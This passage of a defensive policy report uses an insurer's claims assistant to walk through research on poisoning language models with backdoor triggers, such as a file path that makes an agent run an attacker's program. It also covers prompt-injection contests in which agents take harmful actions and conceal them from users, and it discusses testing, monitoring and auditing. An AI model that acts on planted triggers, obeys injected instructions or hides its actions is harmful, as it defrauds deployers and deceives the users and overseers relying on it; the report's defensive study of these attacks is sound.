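The researchers also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning. When they made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference. When they taught OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages,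 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried.

The fine-tuning result matters most to an insurer that trains a model on its own records. Ninety doctored claims would be 9% of a set of 1,000, which a reviewer might notice, but less than 0.1% of a set of 100,000. The experiments didn't involve insurance payments, so an attack on those could need more or fewer doctored claims.

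### A fixed count and a fixed share

Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controls a certain share of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attack needs a share s of T training tokens, and each poisoned document has L tokens, the attacker needs

n = sT / L

documents, and this number grows in proportion to the training data. If an attack needs a fixed count n, the share nL / T instead shrinks as the data grows.

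The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens, but only 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need if every model had required the same share of poisoned tokens as the smallest.

| Training text | Documents needed at a fixed share of 0.0035% | Documents needed at a fixed count |
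|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 312,000 | 250, if the pattern continues |

A larger dataset protects its owner if an attacker has to poison a fixed share of it, because the attacker must then write more documents. But if the attack takes 250 documents regardless of the dataset's size, a larger dataset helps the attacker, who has more places to put them.

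Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the attack, because clean documents never contain it and so give the model no direct evidence about what should follow it.

### What the experiment leaves open

The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The planted behaviour, writing gibberish, was also crude. Users would notice it at once, whereas an attacker who wants fraudulent payments needs the output to look normal. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

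The researchers also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though they did test this for the language-switching backdoor. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on at least 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought the 6.9-billion-parameter model's rate almost to zero. But those examples trained the models to do nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write examples that target it so precisely.

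The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, so they did not have to get them past a crawler and filters. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training data was always the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### From gibberish to actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a much more dangerous behaviour, intended to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website whenever it met the trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison only in the pre-training data. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

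In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the target company's own machines, so the attacker wouldn't have to send anything. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model did so on 10.5% of the prompts. On ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models never ran the command.

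The most effective documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, and didn't look like attacks. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent achieved only 3.2%, instead of 92.7%.

This extends the 2025 result to harmful actions, but it also shows that the figure of 250 documents does not hold in every case. At 0.1%, there were about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times that number. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare string, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. That result comes from a single training run. Even a small rate may be enough for an attacker whose target runs the agent all day, but the attack is far weaker than the headline figure suggests.

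### How much planted text gets through?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how likely an attacker is to get text into a training set by commenting on other people's web pages (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in the saved copies with planted ones. The planted comments survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those that survived passed the filters of an openly documented dataset. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page.

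At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. But the planted comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them would contain only about a thirtieth as much text as the 250 documents in the 2025 experiment. To plant the 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages. The estimated success rate may also be too high, because the researchers didn't post to live sites, where spam protection might have blocked the comments.

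The researchers also tested whether planted comments could make models favour one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the attacker's brand by 19 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, 2.6 points of that increase remained. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

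Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable after clean training. This may be because the two studies tested different behaviours. Other training text about aircraft can weaken a preference for Boeing, but nothing in the clean data contradicts a rule about a rare trigger. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so a buyer can't conclude from either that a large model is safer or less safe.

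Some people already poison training data, mostly in protest against AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three such tools. One is Poison Fountain, which serves crawlers plausible text and code containing errors. The other two are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running tools of these kinds, and one earlier tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a widely used training dataset.

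Only 14 of the 564 documents came from Poison Fountain, and they didn't share a trigger, so they are very unlikely to have planted a backdoor. The study shows that material made to spoil training data can pass through the usual collection process, but not that any model behaves differently as a result.

### False facts without a trigger

An attacker may want a model to produce false information. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in Nature Medicine, tested this with medical misinformation. NYU Langone Health reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

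That is a small share, but for a dataset of 260 billion tokens it would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. A fixed number of documents also may not be enough here. A larger dataset contains more true statements about a medicine, so the attacker may have to write more false ones to compete with them.

An attacker who can change a finished model doesn't need access to its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, while the model still performed well on other medical tasks. They confirmed the method on 1,025 false facts. Companies that download open models are at risk because someone could offer an altered copy under a familiar name. Comparing the file's hash with the one the developer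 published would expose the swap.

### Tracing and filtering the data

Records of where data came from make it possible to investigate data poisoning. Zhang and colleagues could count the planted documents because Common Crawl publishes an index and the stored pages. They couldn't do the same for commercial crawlers, whose operators don't publish what they collect or keep.

Records could also help a developer decide what to exclude. Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page for suspicious new comments. These ideas are sensible but untested in their study. They would do little to stop an attacker who publishes articles on his own website, and a developer who excluded every unknown website would lose much useful text.

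Filters remove much of the planted material, though mostly by accident. In the study by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural ones, so the filters were rejecting most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were planted. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

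Zhang and colleagues found that filters check a document's form but not whether its content is correct. Two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code samples they checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters used for a well-known programming dataset, compared with 95.0% of real code. For tarpit text, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. Language models weren't a good substitute for human reviewers in looking for the errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the human reviewers was 0.92, while agreement between the reviewers and each of six models was between 0.16 and 0.57.

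A fixed count makes partial filtering less valuable. If 250 documents are enough and a filter catches 90%, the attacker can plant 2,500.

### Removing a backdoor or finding its trigger

Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, as in the language-switching and brand experiments. It had almost no effect in the agent experiment, where the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. A supplier's assurance that safety training would have removed any poison is therefore not enough.

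Researchers have also tried to find triggers directly. One method flags unusual strings in the input, but it may also flag the typing errors and reference numbers common in legitimate emails, and it would miss a trigger as ordinary as a file path. Other methods reconstruct likely triggers from the model's weights or look for patterns typical of backdoored models. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), methods for detecting a poisoned model after training need access to its internals and a small set of clean data. The developer has both, but a deployer that rents a commercial model over the internet has no access to the internals, so it can only ask whether the developer has done such a search and what it found.

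Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. With prompt injection, the defender acts first and the attacker can adapt to the finished defence. Acting second against poisoning helps a careful developer, but not a deployer who can inspect neither the data nor the model.

### Who may write to the document store

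The deployer can protect its own document store much more easily. A few planted entries can be enough to poison it, so the insurer should control who can make changes rather than rely on noticing an unusual number of them. Two named employees might approve every change to the policy wording, while the system records who changed what and keeps earlier versions to restore.

The insurer should also store customers' letters separately from its own rules. If the assistant searches both together, it may retrieve the real policy clause alongside a letter in which a customer says the insurer covers flood damage. With separate stores, software can restrict coverage lookups to the approved wording. The assistant's notes should be kept with the letters because much of the information in the notes came from customers.

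Access control doesn't stop an authorised employee from approving a false entry, whether by mistake or for money. But because it limits who can approve entries, investigators have a short list of people to question, which they wouldn't have if the false data came from a poisoned web page.

### Why Canada's code names poisoning

The code asks companies to assess cybersecurity risk "including data poisoning", but ISED doesn't explain why it chose this example. In the 2023 consultation, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce recommended security measures based on risk assessments, which it said would help prevent data poisoning, jailbreaking and the theft of intellectual property. Of these three threats, only data poisoning appears in the final measure.

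One plausible reason is that jailbreaking already falls under adversarial testing, a separate measure in the code, and any security department already guards against theft. But security staff might never think to check a collection of web pages for planted text, so poisoning was worth mentioning. Poisoning was also a familiar research subject by 2023, whereas companies had only begun to let language models read email and use tools.

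The example suits developers, who choose the training data, better than it suits deployers of public systems, to whom the measure also applies. A company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model can't inspect the pre-training text. Such a company could easily assume the example is irrelevant and overlook its own document store. ISED later published separate advice for one group of deployers, operators of critical infrastructure. *Operationalizing The GenAI Voluntary Code Of Conduct For Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024) is a guide to managing the risks of the AI they deploy, written partly for their cybersecurity and legal teams.

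### What a deployer can do without the training data

The insurer can ask its supplier where the training text came from, how the supplier handles text from comments and unknown websites, whether it has searched the model for backdoors, and whether it will tell customers if it finds one. A supplier may refuse to name its sources but should be able to describe its checks. If the insurer keeps the emails the assistant has read, it can search them for any trigger discovered later.

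Limits on actions work even if the supplier's answers are wrong. Hu and colleagues consider them the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean data and a backdoored agent still has to carry out a particular action. They recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, allowing only listed operations, and having a person confirm risky operations. The claims assistant's $500 limit and a rule that payments go only to the account on file would restrict a backdoored model just as they restrict one that has read a hostile letter.

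The insurer can also check the assistant's statements against facts that no model controls. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* compares models' output with a medical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and reports that this could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content. The insurer could use a table of covered losses, which ordinary software would consult before any payment. A second language model would be a weaker check because it may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

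Limits on payment accounts and amounts don't help if the planted behaviour is to refuse valid claims. For example, a repair company might want the assistant to reject its competitor's bills. The insurer could detect this by comparing refusal rates between repair companies and having a handler review a sample of refused claims.

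## How can a company show that its system meets the requirement?

A company can show this with an evidence file, a set of dated records that lets someone who didn't build the system check the company's claims about it. The file's first reader usually works for the company. According to CFDIR's *Operationalizing the Gen-AI Voluntary Code of Conduct for Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024), written by a working group from industry and government, the designer of an AI system must show an approving authority inside the organisation that the system is secure and safe enough. At the insurer, the approving authority would be the executive who decides whether the claims assistant goes live. Later readers might include an auditor, a regulator or a court.

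| Step | What the insurer keeps | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Range of use | The claims the assistant may decide, and where all others go | Whether the assistant should have decided a disputed claim |
| Threat list | Each likely attacker, what they can send and what they want | Whether the tests included every attacker on the list |
| Ordinary and unusual cases | Test claims, correct decisions and scores by group | Whether the scores hold up when someone reruns a few claims |
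| Adversarial testing | The testers' knowledge, number of attempts and definition of success, with every successful attack | How hard the testers tried |
| Limits on actions | The assistant's permissions, and results of attempts to exceed them | Whether the limits still work |
| Residual risk | Known weaknesses, the largest plausible loss, and who accepted them | Who knew what at launch |
| Monitoring | Logs, alarms, reviewed samples and incidents | Whether the assistant does as well in use as in the tests |
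| Retesting | The version of each component, with its results | Whether the results apply to the version in use |

The file is much stronger evidence if the insurer writes down its pass marks before testing and keeps the failed results. In the earlier example, the assistant correctly decided 60 of 100 claims with handwritten invoices. If the insurer had set a pass mark of 80% for every group, those claims would have to go to a handler. If it chose the mark after seeing the result, it might be tempted to choose 55% so that the assistant passed. ISED's guide for managers recommends version control and a central document store, which would also show when someone wrote or changed a pass mark.

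### From the threat list to the permissions

The threat list starts from what the assistant can do. David C advises assuming that a successful attacker can do anything that direct access to the system's tools would allow. The insurer's list might include a customer who wants an improper payment, a repair company whose invoices arrive with hundreds of claims, a handler who wants to favour a relative, and a former employee who has read the assistant's instructions. It should also include someone who poisons the model's training data without ever contacting the insurer.

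A written list of permissions may not match what the assistant can do. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal departments, describes an illustrative agent that was only supposed to draft replies and route cases. The ticketing system automatically marked cases as resolved after certain replies, so the agent closed cases that nobody had dealt with. The insurer should therefore try each of the assistant's actions in a test environment and watch what happens in every connected system, including the accounting software.

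### What counts as a successful attack?

Adversarial testers need a definition of success before they start. Software can check a definition such as "the payment system records a payment on a claim that the policy excludes", whereas "the assistant misbehaves" is too vague.

The definition of a successful attack can change the result a great deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the attack success rate was only 8.5% because nearly half of those replies failed the concealment check. For small claims that the assistant pays without anyone reading its reply, the insurer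 should care about a figure like the 16%.

Nasr and colleagues counted a human attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's goal and the agent also finished the user's original task, while an automated attack only had to achieve the attacker's goal. Human attackers still succeeded in more scenarios, so the comparison understates their advantage.

Testers also need a control. *AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs each attacked task with a version without the hostile material. If the assistant wrongly pays 3 of 100 invalid claims without hidden instructions and 8 with them, the attack accounts for about five of the eight errors. The other three are ordinary mistakes that better protection against injection won't fix. The insurer should also count how many valid claims the assistant still pays, because an assistant that refused every claim would otherwise pass the test.

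### People, programs and fixed lists

Testing can combine people, who are good at inventing attacks, with programs that try many variations. Google DeepMind (2025) describes searching for weaknesses by hand as slow and inefficient, and runs an automated attacker against its Gemini models. Google also uses specialised human teams to find new attacks on its Workspace office software.

A few talented testers can greatly increase the number of weaknesses found. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one participant's template worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios with only small changes. An insurer that hires two testers for a week might easily miss something similar. It could improve its chances of finding such weaknesses by paying for each distinct one rather than by the day, and by giving the testers the assistant's instructions. A former employee may already know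 those instructions, and a defence that depends on keeping them secret is fragile.

Testers can run a fixed list of attacks or let attackers adapt to the system. A fixed list is useful for comparing versions, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of how robust a system is. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared the two methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. In the paper's program, a language model writes an attack for each of 132 entries in a catalogue of techniques, then comments on the attacks that failed and rewrites them. The program can also start from the benchmark's own attack and keep improving it.

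The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and in 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. When the program adapted the same attack, the rates were 68.2% and 6.2%, a ratio of 11 to 1. The Haiku figures come from only 97 scenarios, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a buyer who saw only the fixed results would have greatly underestimated the difference in vulnerability.

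Even an adaptive attacker may keep returning to a few techniques that work. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the system survives the best attack of type c. If testers try only the types in a set S, they measure

minimum over c in S of R(c),

which is at least as high as the minimum over all types. Leaving out a type can therefore make the system look better but never worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker evidently hadn't made full use of that technique in its 150 attempts.

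The insurer should therefore ask its testers which techniques they tried and how many distinct weaknesses they found. In another study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a search that kept exploiting what worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that kept exploring succeeded less often, at 40.0%, but found 81, which would give the insurer much more to fix.

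### How many attempts?

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier quotes, rises from 0.2% for one attempt to 2.0% within 15 attempts.

Three attempts per scenario are far too few for a test, even though the insurer blocks a customer after three suspicious emails. Its assistant uses a commercial model that anyone can rent, so a fraudster can guess roughly what the instructions say, build a copy, practise on it a thousand times, and send the insurer only the best result. The copy won't be exact, so some attacks that work on it will fail against the real assistant. Testers could allow several hundred attempts per scenario and report the share of scenarios broken within 1, 10, 100 and all attempts.

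Most of these attack attempts should go through emails and attachments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that indirect attacks like these succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct ones 5.7%, in an older contest with about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Later models resist attacks better, but emails and attachments are still the only way outsiders can reach the claims assistant.

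Testers should attack the whole assistant with its filters and payment rules switched on, then repeat the test with the filters off. If the attacks' success rate jumps from 2% to 60%, the insurer knows that the assistant's resistance to them depends almost entirely on the filters.

### A contest with 271,588 attempts

Dziemian and colleagues report one of the largest published exercises of this kind, a contest run by Gray Swan. The contest lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 distinct attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded.

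All 13 models date from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with successful attacks in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5% of about 19,600. The 0.5% rate could mislead a buyer into thinking Opus 4.5 is almost safe, because participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. They would probably have found many more successful attacks if the contest had lasted twice as long. The same is likely true of the insurer's testers, so if they find few weaknesses, it may only be because the test was short.

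Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound on the agents' single-turn vulnerability, because participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while most real attackers know less. But "upper bound" is too strong, since someone with more time or a new technique might do better. The rates also reflect uneven effort, because a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes.

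The contest also gives a good reason to distrust low attack success rates on public test sets. Gray Swan's researchers turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran them against each model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, but people who attacked that model directly broke it in a third of the scenarios. Most of the benchmark's attacks had originally beaten weaker models, and those rarely work on stronger ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, for example, worked on Opus 4.5.

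Developers may also have seen the attacks. The researchers gave participating companies the data on attacks against their own models to support work on robustness. A model trained on those attacks would score misleadingly well on a benchmark that contains them. Damianakis and Psounis quote a warning in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". Also, no public set contains the insurer's instructions, policy database or payment tool.

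### Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk

If testers can still make the assistant pay an invalid claim in 6 of 100 scenarios after all repairs, someone has to decide whether to launch it.

The assistant can pay at most $500 at a time, and an alarm sounds after ten unusual payments, such as repeated claims for the same kind of loss. A successful attacker therefore gains at most 10 × $500 = $5,000 before the alarm. If the assistant settles 8,000 small claims a year, saving $7.50 of a handler's time on each, it saves $60,000 a year, and it would take at least 12 such attackers a year to cancel out the saving. The insurer doesn't know how many there will be and can't work it out from the 6% found in the tests. But if it would expect two or three even in a bad year, it can reasonably accept the financial risk.

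The $5,000 limit holds only if payments stop when the alarm sounds, and an alarm doesn't stop payments or recover money by itself. If it sounds at 6 p.m. on Friday, nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday, and the attacker obtains one payment an hour, the insurer loses another 62 × $500 = $31,000. The alarm should therefore pause automatic payments without waiting for a person.

The limit also depends on the payments looking unusual. A patient attacker could make every claim look ordinary, or stay just below the threshold. If the count restarts each month, nine unusual payments a month would cost $54,000 a year without setting off the alarm. A yearly cap on automatic payments per policy would help, because it applies even when the claims look ordinary.

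If the alarm counts payments separately for each customer, 20 people who learn the same trick could each take $4,500, or $90,000 in total. If it counts payments across all customers, honest claims after a hailstorm could set it off. The insurer might use both counts, with a higher threshold for the combined one, and accept that automatic payments will sometimes stop when customers most want them.

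Most importantly, the calculation leaves out harm that isn't measured in payments. An attacker might get the assistant to include another customer's medical details in a draft reply that a busy handler then sends. A payment limit wouldn't prevent this, and the insurer can't undo the disclosure. A repair company might also get the assistant to reject a competitor's valid invoices, which would save the insurer money but leave its customers with the loss.

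The insurer should therefore make a separate decision for each action.

| Action | Worst result if an attacker controls it | Can the insurer reverse it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to $500 to the account on file | False claims paid until payments stop | Partly, by recovering some of the money | Allow, with caps and an automatic pause |
| Read the policy for the current claim | The claimant's own details appear in a reply | Little to reverse | Allow |
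| Search every customer's file | A stranger receives medical or financial details | No | Don't allow |
| Refuse a claim | An honest customer goes unpaid | Yes, if someone notices | Leave to a handler |

Under David C's test, a use may not suit a language model if the system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk. Paying small claims passes this test, but searching every customer's file does not. The insurer can still keep the assistant, because ordinary software can look up the policy number and give the model only the matching file. But a product such as a chatbot that answers strangers' emails by searching all the insurer's records would need access to every customer's file. The insurer shouldn't build that product with a language model unless it can find a design that doesn't need this access.

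The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*, published with France's cyber security agency, is stricter and recommends prohibiting the use of AI to automate critical actions. The summary doesn't define "critical". The insurer probably wouldn't be critically affected by a $480 payment for spoiled food, but refusing to cover a family's emergency hotel costs after a fire may well be critical to the family.

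The company should record in the file who accepted the risk, why, and what would lead it to reconsider the decision. The person who accepts the risk should not be the project manager, who has an interest in launching on time.

### Monitoring after launch

The insurer needs enough records to reconstruct any decision. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include everything the model reads and writes and its tool calls. The Government of Canada adds that an agent shouldn't be able to change its own logs, and that departments should record the raw details of tool calls only when they need them. The insurer has to balance detailed logging against the risk of theft, because a full log of claims emails contains a lot of medical and financial information. It could keep full text for a few months under strict access controls and shorter records for longer.

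Handlers can also review a random sample of decisions. Suppose they check 50 a month and investigate if they find six or more mistakes. If the assistant is still right 95% of the time, the check will cause a false alarm about once every two years. If its accuracy has fallen to 85%, the check has a 78% chance of detecting the drop in the first month.

Such a sample is much worse at catching fraud. If handlers review 600 of the year's 8,000 automatic payments, and an attacker obtained ten of the 8,000, the handlers have only about a 54% chance of seeing even one of the ten. They might also not recognise it as fraud. Alarms based on failed payment attempts and repeated claims are more useful for detecting fraud.

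The insurer also needs a way to stop the assistant from outside, as the Government of Canada's guide recommends. The evidence that this works comes from a drill. A tester triggers the alarm in a copy of the system and records how long payments take to stop and how long handlers take to find and correct the affected claims.

### Retesting after each update

Test results apply only to the version the insurer tested. The guide tells departments to reassess an agent's risks when its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. The insurer should also reassess them when the model or its instructions change. A supplier that hosts the model could replace it at any time, so the insurer's contract should require the supplier to give notice first.

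A higher average score isn't enough reason to approve an update. Suppose the old model decides 950 of 1,000 test claims correctly and the new one 960. The new model may have corrected 35 old mistakes and made 25 new ones. If most of the new mistakes are on handwritten claims from elderly customers, the insurer may want to keep the old model for those claims or send them to handlers. It can find such a pattern only by comparing the two models claim by claim.

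Training that protects a system against attacks through one channel can also make it more vulnerable through another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injected instructions in the results of its tools, but early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in. An insurer that tested such a version only through its document reader would have seen an improvement, while a handler who pasted a customer's letter into the assistant would have faced a greater risk.

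After each update, testers should rerun the attacks that succeeded before, then search for new ones. Rerunning old attacks shows whether known weaknesses have returned, but it reveals little about new weaknesses because those attacks targeted the old model.

### Who should do what?

No single company can produce the whole file. The model's developer can inspect its training data but has never seen the insurer's claims. The supplier that built the assistant can test it with simulated attacks before the sale, but doesn't know which permissions each customer will enable. The insurer knows its own claims and permissions but can't inspect the model's internals.

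| Step | Developer of the model or assistant | Insurer as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Range of use | States what it designed and tested the product for | Decides which claims the assistant handles |
| Ordinary and unusual cases | Tests across many tasks | Tests on its own claims |
| Poisoning | Checks training data and searches for backdoors | Controls changes to its policy database |
| Adversarial testing | Attacks the model and the standard product | Attacks the assistant with its own data, tools and permissions |
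| Residual risk | Discloses weaknesses it can't fix | Decides whether to accept them |
| Use and updates | Tracks reported incidents and gives notice of changes | Monitors, reports incidents and retests |

Canada's code, published by ISED, lists no cybersecurity duty for an insurer that bought its assistant ready-made if the public can't use the assistant. The assistant is still exposed to prompt injection because it reads thousands of emails and attachments from strangers. ISED could close this gap by extending its cybersecurity measure to managers of systems that process material from outside the organisation.

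Defenders of the code can reply that the insurer has other duties and sources of advice. In its guide, ISED asks all managers to consider cybersecurity and malicious use when they assess risks, and suggests adversarial testing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's advice on AI is for organisations of all sizes, whether or not their systems are public. The Centre recommends regular testing against prompt injection and poisoning, less exposure to untrusted content, and emergency shutdown procedures. Existing law also still applies alongside the code, including the federal privacy law, which requires businesses to protect personal information with suitable safeguards.

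This reply is enough for a careful insurer, which would follow the advice anyway, but it is less convincing as a defence of the code. The guide suggests steps that managers "may consider", and its detailed security steps apply only to public-facing systems. The privacy law would cover a leaked medical file, but not a $480 payment on a false claim or the wrongful refusal of an honest customer's claim. An insurer could therefore sign the code, keep every listed commitment, and never test whether a letter can control its payments.

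### What an outside auditor can verify

An outside auditor can check that the insurer's records exist, are dated correctly and refer to the version in use. She can try to pay $501 from the assistant's account, set off the alarm in a test copy, and ask the executive who accepted the remaining risk how he understood that risk. She can also have her own testers attack the assistant with letters that neither the insurer nor its supplier has seen.

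Rerunning a sample of the insurer's tests will catch widespread misreporting but may miss a few false results. Suppose the insurer reports that the assistant resisted 200 hostile letters, and ten of those results are false. An auditor who reruns 20 letters chosen at random has about a 66% chance of including at least one false result. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. The auditor should therefore run each letter several times before judging whether the reported result is true.

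She can't easily tell whether the insurer ran other tests and left them out of the file. If the insurer sent her its test plan and pass marks in advance, she would notice a missing result. She also can't check a hosted model's training data or confirm that it contains no backdoor. She has to rely on the developer's documents for both, unless the developer gives her access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that contracts with AI vendors include audit rights, though a small insurer may not get them.

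An auditor can report that particular testers, with stated knowledge and a stated number of attempts, broke the assistant in a certain number of scenarios on a certain date. She cannot certify that no attack will succeed, so a buyer should prefer such a report to a certificate that calls the assistant "secure".

Some certificates cover a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI, rather than the product. A summary on Mondaq lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify these systems. A certified insurer may have an excellent procedure for approving updates and still have an assistant that follows instructions hidden in white text on an invoice. Before relying on a supplier's certificate, the insurer should ask whether the auditor tested the assistant with attacks or only reviewed the company's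 procedures.
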